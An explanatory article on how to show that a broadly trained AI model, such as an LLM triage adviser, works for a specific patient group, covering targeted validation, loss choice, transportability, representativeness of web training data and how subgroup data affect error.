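# Showing that a broadly trained AI model works for a specific group of patients

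## What does it mean to say that a model works for a group of patients?

A broadly trained AI model has learned from very large, mixed data, such as web text or many collections of images, and was not built for a single medical use or patient population. The best-known kind is the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy organization, 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites this figure as one reason to test what the chatbots advise.

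Companies also build medical products on these models and test them on a broad set of cases. But a buyer often cares about particular patients, such as people in their eighties for a nursing home or pregnant women for a maternity clinic. Statisticians met this problem well before language models existed, in work on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of, say, a heart attack from features such as age and blood pressure. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that nobody should call such a model "valid" in general, only valid for the populations and settings in which someone has assessed it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives three reasons: patients vary from place to place, measurement procedures vary too, and both change over time.

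In an invented example, a company sells a chat-based triage adviser that runs on a broadly trained language model (triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care). The patient types in symptoms, and the adviser recommends the emergency department now, a doctor within two days, a routine appointment, or care at home. The company tested it on 1,000 adult cases from a health advice line's records and compared each recommendation with the one a panel of doctors had agreed on. The adviser was wrong on 70 cases, or 7%. Only 40 of the 1,000 patients were aged 80 or over. The company now wants to claim that the adviser works for that age group.

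### Five parts of a claim

The claim that a model works for patients aged 80 and over is incomplete until someone specifies the system, the task, the loss, the target population and its setting, and the threshold for acceptable performance.

The system is everything between the patient's problem and the advice they receive: the model, the instructions the company wrote for it, any search tool, and the person typing. Changing the instructions alone can change a score substantially. Hua and colleagues gave patient messages to 11 models and scored each reply by the action it recommended. With no instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to each possible action. Adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised 10 of the 11 scores, and the range rose to between 46.9 and 63.4.

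The person typing matters at least as much. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and let some of them consult a language model. Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Some users left out details that the model needed, and some dropped a correct suggestion. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the experiment shows that a model's score on its own can be a poor guide to how well it works when people use it. If a daughter types for her 85-year-old father, how well the model works for him depends partly on her. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports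 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar principle, under which it would evaluate the finished device and not the underlying model alone.

The task needs the same care, including the form of the answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) ran 60 written cases through ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The tool had to choose one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the same 60 cases to six leading general models in several formats. The 52% figure comes entirely from four of the cases. On those four, the models under-triaged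 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered a patient-style message in free prose. When they read the same message but had to reply with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

In every free-prose miss, the model advised getting seen the same day, which the AI judges scored as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "emergency department now". Whether that is a dangerous failure or a quirk of scoring depends on what task the test was meant to represent. The experiment does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself. The models also answered anew in each format, so part of the difference between formats may be a real change in their advice.

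Loss is the score for the error on one case. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong recommendation and 0 for a right one, and the company's 7% is an average of these losses. It treats all errors alike, which is a strange choice for triage. Suppose two advisers are each wrong on 70 of 1,000 cases, an error rate of 7%. The first sends 60 patients to more urgent care than they need and 10 to less urgent care. The second sends 20 to more urgent care and 50 to less. If under-triaging a patient has a loss of 10 and over-triaging a patient has a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.16 for the first adviser and 0.52 for the second.

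The target population is the group of patients for whom the company makes the claim, in the setting where they will use the product. Sperrin and colleagues give the example of T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its makers developed and tested it on patients from Manchester hospitals, and the results are good evidence for Manchester, but a hospital in London would need a new test of the model. A further study in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for either city, though it would be valuable to a hospital in Sydney. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, also point out that UK Biobank, a large and popular research dataset, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data doesn't show how well a model works for anyone older. In the triage example, people of 80 and over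 who write in from home are one target population, and nursing-home residents whose carers write in for them are another.

Loss and population together define risk, the average loss over a population. (Doctors also use "risk" for a patient's chance of a bad outcome; the context usually makes clear which is meant.) *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) writes the quantity of interest as

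E[ L(Y, h(X)) | S = 0 ]

X stands for the patient's recorded features, or covariates, such as age, illnesses and language. The model's output is h(X), the correct answer is Y, and L is the loss. S = 0 marks the target population, and S = 1 marks the source population, meaning the patients who supplied the labelled test cases (cases with a known correct answer). The 7% is an estimate of the risk for S = 1, but the company's claim is about S = 0.

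The threshold is the part companies most easily leave out. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that the point at which performance becomes inadequate is a subjective judgment. That is a reason to make it early, because a company that sets its threshold after seeing a result of 7% will probably choose one above 7%, which lets the model pass. Riley and colleagues advise settling a related number, the level of estimated risk at which a doctor should act, before the analysis and in discussion with clinicians and patients.

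A complete version of the company's claim might then be that, when a patient or relative does the typing, the adviser as sold picks the wrong level of urgency, out of four, for at most 10% of people aged 80 and over who contact the service from home. The main advantage of this claim over "it works" is that it can be proved false.

### Ranking patients and getting their risk right

The triage adviser gives a recommendation, which is either right or wrong. Many medical models instead give a probability, which is judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the c statistic, also called the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. What counts as high depends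 on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is harder. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a stated risk of 20% have the outcome.

A model can lose discrimination or calibration in a new group. A triage scale that nurses already use shows both losses. In *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, Nguyen (2026) studied 418,025 emergency department stays at one Boston hospital. At arrival, a nurse gives each patient a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Nguyen compared these levels with critical outcomes, defined as death in the hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The c statistic was 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.754 for those aged 80 and over.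 Calibration was worse still, with 1.96 times as many critical outcomes among older patients as younger patients' results at the same levels would predict.

Nguyen's figures on under-triage also show why the choice of loss matters. Among patients who had a critical outcome, nurses had placed 11.1% of those aged 80 and over in the three less urgent levels, compared with 14.0% of younger patients, so the scale looks safer for the older group. But critical outcomes were about three times as common in the older group, so there were 1.42 such misses per 100 arrivals among older patients and 0.55 per 100 among younger ones. Both comparisons are correct, but a hospital that wants to know how many very old patients will wait too long needs the rate per 100 arrivals.

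### Training data, test data and averages

Training data are the cases a model learned from, and test data are the cases used to measure its performance. The two have to be separate because a model usually does better on cases it has already seen. Collins and colleagues fitted models to samples of different sizes from a trial with 20,207 trauma patients and scored each model on its own training sample. In the smallest samples, the c statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model fitted to all the patients. When models are trained on web-scale data, published test cases can end up in the training data. Hua and colleagues keep about half of their final test cases private to guard against this.

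A group of patients can be missing from the training data or the test data. An adviser trained on few patients over 80 may be bad at helping them, and testing it on few of them won't reliably show how well it does.

The company's average error rate doesn't show how well the adviser works for the oldest patients. Suppose the adviser was wrong on 70 of 1,000 patients, and the oldest group has 40 patients. If 10 of the errors were in that group, the error rate was 25% for the oldest patients and about 6% for everyone else. If only 1 was, the rates were 2.5% and about 7%. The company can look up which of these happened, but with only 40 patients, a single extra error raises the group's rate by 2.5 percentage points.

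A model may score higher on the group than on other patients. *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* tested models that others have since surpassed. In that test, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 on geriatric cases and 0.67 on young patients' cases. The older patients had common problems of the heart, muscles and joints, while the younger ones had less common hormonal diseases. The older patients' illnesses may have been easier for the models, so the higher score might not hold for an 85-year-old with a rare disease.

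### From the patients tested to the patients in the claim

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generalizability from transportability by how the target population relates to the development population, the patients whose data were used to build the model. Generalizability is whether performance holds up in a target population that includes the development population as a non-random part, while transportability is whether it holds up in a distinct population. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular disease and was developed with data from adults in Manchester hospitals. Its performance across all UK hospitals is a matter of generalizability, because they include the Manchester hospitals. Its performance in patients who visit a family doctor is a matter of transportability.

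These definitions need some adjustment for a broadly trained model. Nobody can describe the development population of a model that learned from the web, so the comparison has to start from the source population, the patients behind the test cases. The triage example fits neither definition exactly. Only 40 of the 1,000 patients tested belong to the target population of people aged 80 and over, so the two populations overlap, but the target does not contain the source. Ploddi and colleagues mention performance across age groups as a kind of generalizability. But the company's practical problem is still transport, since nearly all of its evidence comes from people outside the group in the claim.

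Sperrin and colleagues use the term "validation gap" for the difference between the patients a model was tested on and the patients it is intended for. The company can deal with this gap in two ways.

The company can argue from its data on other patients. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, consider the case in which researchers know the covariates and outcomes in the source population but only the covariates in the target population. The company would keep its 1,000 labelled cases, collect covariates from people over 80 who use the service, and give more weight to the labelled cases that resemble them. Doctors would not have to label new cases. This method assumes that patients who look alike in the records get equally good advice whatever their age. There is reason to doubt this, since Nguyen notes that acute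 illness in old people often comes with little fever and without the classic symptoms, and with confusion instead of a pain that the patient can point to. If the records do not capture such differences, reweighting the younger patients cannot account for them.

The other way, targeted evaluation, is to test the adviser on labelled cases from the target population. The company would gather cases from people aged 80 and over who contact the service from home, ask the doctors' panel for the right recommendation on each, and count the adviser's errors. The argument then no longer relies on the assumption about younger patients. But this testing takes money and doctors' time, and for a group such as patients with a very rare disease there may not be enough cases.

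## What could "representative" mean for training data gathered from the web?

Gathering new test cases from people over 80 is slow and expensive, so the company behind the triage adviser might instead argue that its model learned from data that already represent them. To support that argument, somebody would have to know what is in the data. FDA staff wrote in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for the agency's digital health advisers, that developers often train generative models on datasets so large that they "typically cannot know everything about the dataset contents". The paper is not official guidance, but its description fits the company. The company probably knows even less than the developer because, as the paper notes, firms that build medical products on these models usually didn't train them.

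According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), the advisers recommended that companies describe the data behind a device, including patient demographics. That request is reasonable for a model trained on hospital records but much harder to meet for one trained on web pages. Even a developer who had read every page would first have to decide what "representative" means.

### Four meanings of a representative sample

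The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected uses of the phrase "representative sample" in a series of papers that began in 1979. The online textbook chapter *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions in the series, all common. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses a shorter list of six. Two of the six are of little use here: the sample as a "typical" example, and the unsupported claim that a sample is representative. Four ideas from this literature could help the company.

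A miniature is a sample that has the same proportions as the population for every feature that matters. If 5% of a country's people are 80 or over, so are 5% of the sample.

Absence of selective forces means that nothing about a person made them more or less likely to end up in the sample. Random sampling aims for this.

Coverage means that the sample includes every relevant kind of person, in whatever proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname it Noah's Ark.

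Some samples are good enough for only one purpose. A few patients over 80 who had heart attacks without chest pain would be enough to refute the idea that heart attacks always cause chest pain, but a doctor could not estimate from them how often chest pain is absent.

Researchers who build datasets mostly claim coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in one track of a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. They found claims of coverage in 66, claims that the data were a miniature of the population in 15, and bare assertions of representativeness in 10.

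Making the data a miniature of the population is the oldest of the four ambitions. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who in the 1890s compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents. They also explain that nobody can fully achieve it, because a perfect miniature would have to match the population on every feature and every combination of features. Five age bands, two sexes and ten illnesses that a patient either has or lacks make 10,240 kinds of patient. Adding twenty languages raises the number to 204,800.

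In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed applying the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. In modern terms, researchers who know each person's chance of selection can include far too many people over 80 and still get accurate figures for the whole population by giving each of those people less weight. Kruskal and Mosteller similarly advised anyone who calls a sample representative to say how it was drawn.

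### Web pages are not patients

A miniature of a patient population must be made up of patients, but a web collection is made up of documents. Zheng (2026) makes this point in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* about tools that fetch medical texts to support a model's answer. Researchers can divide patients by outcome, treatment or age, but they can only retrieve and rank documents. A web page about hip fractures may describe no patients, one patient, or a trial with thousands. The number of pages about each patient also varies, from perhaps a thousand for a famous case to none for an 88-year-old woman who never goes online and whose doctor never writes about her.

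There is also no sampling frame, meaning a list of the people who could have been selected. The textbook *Bit by Bit* illustrates the idea with the failed *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election, which took its 10 million names mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. Historians can say who was missing from that list, but nobody has such a list for the people whose illnesses appear on the web. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes more generally that a sample cannot be shown to represent a population whose distribution is unknown.

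Many factors affect which medical text appears on the web. People write about illnesses that frighten or embarrass them, doctors publish unusual cases, and some languages have far more medical text than others. Using hospital records would not remove the problem, since, as Zheng notes, a laboratory result may be missing because the doctor thought the test unnecessary, and a diagnosis may be present because an insurer required it.

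Developers then change the mix again by removing duplicates, filtering out pages that look low in quality and repeating sources they trust. Suppose a collection starts with 1,000 forum posts in which relatives describe an old person's symptoms and 1,000 journal pages on the same illnesses. A quality filter keeps 10% of the posts and 80% of the journal pages. The families' share falls from a half to a ninth, which could matter a great deal for an AI adviser that will read messages from a patient's daughter. Later training on a much smaller set of chosen or rated answers shifts the model's behavior further, so even an exact count of the original pages would not fully describe what shaped it.

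Coverage is easier to assess, because the company can check whether the collection contains anything on a subject without knowing the right proportions. For example, it could look for descriptions of infections that show up in old people as confusion, with little fever. Finding none would be a serious warning, but finding some would be weaker evidence, because a model may learn little from a few such pages.

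Favoring coverage can also make a model less accurate overall, as an experiment by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard shows. They used US census data on 195,665 Californians to predict income from features such as age, education and hours worked. They fitted the same simple model to all the training data, to a miniature one-fifth the size, and to a sample of that smaller size that favored unusual people. The miniature did almost as well as the full data, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912. The sample that favored unusual people had an error about 5% higher, at 0.8321. But it produced a smaller gap between predictions for White and Native American people, measured at 0.164 against 0.240 for the miniature.

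Native Americans were 0.9% of these Californians, so the miniature contained only about 280 of them among its 31,306 people. The experiment does not show whether coverage would help such a group, because its measure compares the predictions made for two groups, not how accurate those predictions are. The model was also a linear regression, which fits everyone with one set of coefficients. A large language model has more capacity to learn separate patterns for separate groups, so the drawbacks of coverage may be smaller.

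### Why a huge sample can be worth very little

One might still hope that selection stops mattering when there is enough data. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far that is true for the simplest task, which is using the average of a sample to estimate the average of a population. His identity is

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

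Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, which is larger when people differ more. The remaining term, ρ, is the "data defect correlation", which is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and the quantity.

To derive the identity, let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the quantity. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). None of this depends on how people came to be in the sample, so the identity holds for any sample whose recorded values are true.

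Meng applied this formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed, very roughly, that all the late polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Data from a large election survey suggested that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. Suppose that half of all voters supported him. The error is then −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5, or about −0.025, and the polls show him at 47.5%. A small difference in response rates is enough to produce this correlation, such as 0.95% among his supporters and 1.05% among everyone else.

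Meng then calculated how large a simple random sample would have to be to have the same mean squared error. He calls this the effective sample size, and it is about f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ², or 400 people. Statisticians often use the term only for precision lost through weighting, whereas Meng's version also counts bias. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million people as a simple random sample would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, when the real one is about five points.

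Random sampling avoids this because it keeps ρ tiny, at around 0.00005 for a population the size of the US electorate. When people select themselves, ρ may be much larger. If it were 0.05, which most researchers would consider very weak, answers from half the electorate, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for the 2024 election with a survey of 60,000 people. To make the sample resemble the population, the pollsters drew adults from census data and, for each one, picked the most similar person in their pool on features such as gender and race. Trump's supporters were still underrepresented, with a correlation of −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout. The 4,035 respondents in California were only as informative as 13 randomly chosen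 people, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as 17. Those figures include respondents who did not vote, so they probably overstate the loss of information somewhat. Even so, matching on recorded features did not make the sample match the population in its support for Trump.

Meng and Chooi could calculate the correlation ρ only because the election results later became known. It can't be calculated from the sample alone, which contains nobody who stayed out. A value from an earlier election can help if selection into the sample stays similar. When Chooi used the 2016 value to correct the 2024 figures, the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. But no event like an election reveals the full set of patients behind a web crawl, so the developer has no earlier value to use.

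The identity gives the error in an average, and Meng left predictions about individuals to a separate paper. The triage adviser has to respond correctly to the message it receives, which doesn't require estimating the average urgency of patients on the web. It might learn that sudden weakness on one side of the body calls for an ambulance from text in which 85-year-olds are far too rare or far too common. So a large ρ in the training data does not by itself mean bad advice. There is also no population size from which to calculate f.

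The mix of patients in the training text still matters, though in a less exact way. Developers train a model mostly by lowering its average loss over that text. If only one part in 100,000 of the text is about a particular kind of patient, the model can do badly on those patients with little effect on the average.

### The epidemiologists' dispute

Epidemiologists have also debated when a sample needs to resemble a population. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) criticized researchers for exalting representativeness. They accepted that opinion polls and some public-health work need representative samples, but rejected the belief that studies of causes need them too. The classic example supporting their view is the long study of British doctors that helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Doctors are not representative of the British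 public, but tobacco harms other people's lungs as well.

Their argument is especially strong for subgroups. As *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* explains it, several unrepresentative samples, such as one for each age group, can reveal an effect that a single pooled sample would hide. Stang and Jöckel defended representative samples on this point, and Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) rejected the defense in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*. The triage company's test sample copies the users' proportions, so it includes only 40 patients aged 80 or over, too few for a precise estimate of the adviser's error rate in that group. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error of an estimate from 40 cases is 4.7 percentage points. A sample of 500 such patients and 500 younger ones would reduce it to 1.3 points but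 would look much less like the service's users.

The journal invited replies. Elwood (2013) held that a study's objectives should decide its design. Nohr and Olsen (2013) pointed out that after a cause is discovered, someone has to find out how important it is in a given population. That depends on which other causes are present there, and the mix changes over time. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) counted all three invited replies as agreeing with them in their rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference*. Rothman (2014) continued the criticism in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*.

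Rothman's side seems right that the people in a study of causes need not match the proportions of any larger population. But an unrepresentative sample can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a cause. If the heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are fitter than other heavy drinkers, drinking will look safer than it is.

Both sides of the dispute apply to the triage adviser. Training it is closer to studying causes, since the model can learn how a stroke looks from patients very different from the service's users. Measuring its error rate among people aged 80 and over is closer to running a poll. The result is an average over a particular population at a particular time, and even Rothman and his colleagues wanted a representative sample for that.

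### What the company can ask of each kind of data

For training data, the meanings of "representative" worth keeping are coverage and fitness for a purpose. They work best together because no dataset can cover everything, so coverage has to be judged against a purpose. Meng makes the same point about data quality in general: a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Medical textbooks might prepare a model well to name a condition from a tidy description but badly to interpret a worried message from a relative. A developer can search for both kinds of text, and some researchers count how often diseases and groups of people appear in medical collections. These counts only measure mentions, and a model may still give bad advice to a group that many pages mention.

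Test data differ from training data gathered from the web, although laws such as the EU's AI Act ask for both training and test data to be "representative." Each test case belongs to a patient. The company can define the target population as the people aged 80 and over who contact its service from home, and use the service's log of contacts as the sampling frame. It can also decide how cases are selected for the test, so it can use Neyman's representative method.

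Meng's identity applies exactly here, with the loss on each case in place of G, because an error rate is an average. Suppose that a million people aged 80 and over contact the service in a year and that the adviser would be wrong on 10% of them. The company tests it on 1,000 who agree to take part. People whose cases the adviser gets wrong are half as likely to agree, perhaps because many of them are confused or very ill. The test will then show an error rate of about 5.3%. The correlation between taking part and having a case the adviser gets wrong is only about −0.005, similar to the correlation in Meng's polls, but it makes the 1,000 cases about as accurate as a random sample of 40.

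If the company instead drew 1,000 contacts at random from the log and had doctors label every one, the expected result would be 10%, with a standard error of just under one percentage point. The company could do this without knowing anything about the training data. The result would cover only people who appear in the log, so it would miss a patient who gave up before sending a message.

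## Does the make-up of the training data predict performance for a group?

Suppose the company behind the triage adviser searches a web collection and counts the pages about people over 80. That count would support a claim about error rates only if groups that appear more often in the training data got better answers by a predictable amount. Researchers have looked for such a relationship in text, medical images and heart recordings, and it is clearest for single words.

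### Rare words and rare diagnoses

Doctors write notes in shorthand, such as "AVSS" for "afebrile, vital signs stable". Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, studied whether language models understand such terms better when those terms are common in the web text they learned from. They estimated how many documents could help a model learn a term by counting those that contain both the abbreviation and its full form. "CA" can mean cancer or California, so they also had GPT-4o read up to 500 of these documents and judge how many used the medical meaning.

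The counts predicted accuracy fairly well. In 5,887 snippets of hospital notes covering 59 acronyms, the correlation between a meaning's count and a model's accuracy on that meaning ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models.

Terms common on the web are often not the ones hospitals use most. Jia and colleagues also wrote MedLingo, a test of 100 questions about shorthand from one hospital's discharge notes. They compared how often each term occurs in those notes with its estimated count in Dolma, an open collection of 4.5 terabytes of text.

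| Term | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimated) | Uses in the hospital's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma, a brain tumor | 204,479 | 1,824 |

Across the 100 terms, the correlation between the two counts was only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the AVSS question wrong.

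*Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that answers diagnostic exam questions using only counts of how often each clinical concept appears with each diagnosis in a body of text. The program was about as accurate as language models trained on the same text. The program and a model combined were more accurate than either alone, so the model probably relied on more than these counts.

Models still perform poorly on rare diagnoses. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) reports on models trained to predict diagnosis codes, in a dataset where 153 common codes made up 82.8% of all code occurrences. On a measure that penalizes both missed and false diagnoses, the largest model scored 40.1 out of 100 on the common codes and 9.6 on codes it had seen fewer than ten times. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when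 the prompt contained the relevant findings.

A low count in the training data is therefore a warning sign for a claim about patients with a rare disease. It is less of a warning for a claim about very old patients, because a model trained on little text about 85-year-olds with pneumonia has still been trained on a great deal about pneumonia, and some of that will apply to them.

### Mentions of groups of people

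Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted how often 89 diseases appear near words for groups of people in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. White people were the racial or ethnic group mentioned most often for 87 of the diseases. They also had official US prevalence figures for 15 of the diseases, and Indigenous people often had the highest prevalence.

To measure which groups the models associated with each disease, they then had each model score sentences stating that patients with the disease usually belong to a certain group, and ranked the groups by score. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For models trained only on the Pile, tau between the model's ranking and the ranking by real prevalence was close to zero. For other open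 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the median was −0.05 and the highest value was 0.33.

The rankings did not follow the Pile closely either. They matched the counts somewhat better than they matched reality, especially for gender, but the larger models followed the gender counts less closely than the smaller ones did. The counts are also rough, because the search did not distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells".

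In *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), Hansen, Andersen and colleagues searched RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, for 18 diseases. Only about 8% of disease mentions had a racial term within the same 100 words. Of those terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. One possible reason is that writers often leave out a patient's race when the patient is white.

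Hansen and colleagues compared these figures with the patients GPT-4 generated when an earlier research team asked it for typical cases. For high blood pressure, the text mentioned Black people slightly too often, and far too many of GPT-4's patients were Black. For tuberculosis, the text mentioned Hispanic people too rarely, but GPT-4 generated too many Hispanic patients. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in, but counts of mentions are a poor predictor if the model's bias can run in the opposite direction.

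Neither project counted mentions of old age or scored diagnoses or advice. A model could associate a disease with the wrong group and still recognize it in a patient who describes the symptoms.

Choosing better sources does not reliably fix the associations. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, 2025) built HC4, a collection of 89 billion tokens (word pieces) from medical journals, guidelines and similar sources. They trained three model designs on HC4 and on equal amounts of text from each of two general collections, nine models in all. They then gave the models cases of patients in pain, changed the stated ethnicity, sex or age, and recorded how the probability of naming each painkiller shifted.

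The HC4 models had different biases from the models trained on general text, but not fewer. They tended to give elderly patients fewer opioids, while the general-text models tended to give them more pain relief. The HC4 models also prescribed more painkillers when the patient was American Indian or Middle Eastern than in the neutral version of the case. Models with different designs sometimes behaved differently even when trained on the same text. This kind of test shows that a model reacts to the patient's description, but not which prescription is right. The models were very small, at 124 to 179 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the effects to shrink in larger ones.

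### How error falls as a group gets more cases

Counting mentions in finished collections leaves open what would happen if a developer added more cases from a group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for this:

risk for the group ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the number from everyone, including the group. σ² reflects how much the model's error depends on the number of cases from the group, and τ² how much it depends on the total number of cases. The exponents p and q set how quickly the error falls as each number grows. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects, perhaps because the symptoms alone do not determine the answer.

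Suppose that for the triage adviser's patients aged 80 and over, σ² is 0.8, τ² is 2, δ is 0.04 and both exponents are ½. A training set of 10,000 cases, 400 of them from this group, gives an error rate of 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.04, or 10%. Adding 30,000 younger patients lowers it to 9%. Adding 1,200 patients aged 80 and over instead lowers it to 7.9%. If σ² were zero, the age of the added patients would make no difference.

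The formula also gives the best mix for a training set of fixed size. Each extra case should go to the group where it most reduces the average error across all patients, so in the best mix that reduction is the same for every group. Each group's share of the training set is then proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the patients. If 4% of patients are over 80, p is ½ and σ² is the same for everyone, the over-80s should make up about 11% of the training set. A model trained on a set with only 4% over 80 would have a higher average error across all patients, even though most of them are younger.

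Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In one, a model had to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. For patients aged 55 and over, nearly all the improvement came from adding images from that age group, with p at about 0.2. At that rate, doubling the number of those images reduces the loss by 13%, and halving the loss takes 32 times as many. For younger patients, performance also improved as the total number of images grew.

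The fitted numbers vary too much between samples to be used for planning. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues used a small pilot sample of book reviews to choose the best mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000 reviews. Across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They first trained models on a random part of a dataset, then trained them further on new sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its further training included only them or none of them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training included none from that source. Neither the group's share of the earlier training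 data nor the model's initial accuracy on the group predicted whether the group's share of the further training data would affect performance.

How the model represented the groups internally did predict it. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers before it gives an answer. If X-rays of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, whatever the model learns from one age group also works for the other. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for models in which only the final step changes. If the distance between the two groups' lists is ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the mix of groups can move a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε at 0.03 and overall accuracy unchanged, the limit is six percentage points.

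They also tested two radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the data for further training by X-ray view raised accuracy by two or three points, while balancing it by sex or race made little difference. The age groups were further apart than the sex or race groups, but closer together than the X-ray view groups. All the groupings were coarse, so a result for "older patients" might not hold for people over 80.

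Other evidence seems to support the simple view that a model does better on groups with more training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a chest X-ray model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 in all three datasets with age records, and worse on younger and older patients, who were scarcer in training. But X-rays of old people may be harder to read, and comparing results across age groups can't separate that from a shortage of data. Alloula and colleagues could separate the two because they changed only the training mix. *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that training on a single group could help when there were few examples of the disease, but the advantage sometimes shrank or reversed when there were more.

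### When added data make a model worse

A developer who wants data on more patients from a particular group usually has to get it from another hospital, whose records differ in other ways too. Rolf's formula, which implies that more data never hurt, doesn't account for these differences.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset with models trained on the same images plus those from another. They divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded the accuracy for the group where each model did worst. Adding the other hospital's images lowered this worst-group accuracy in 43% of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from the added hospital. When they held the total number of images fixed, it fell in 51%.

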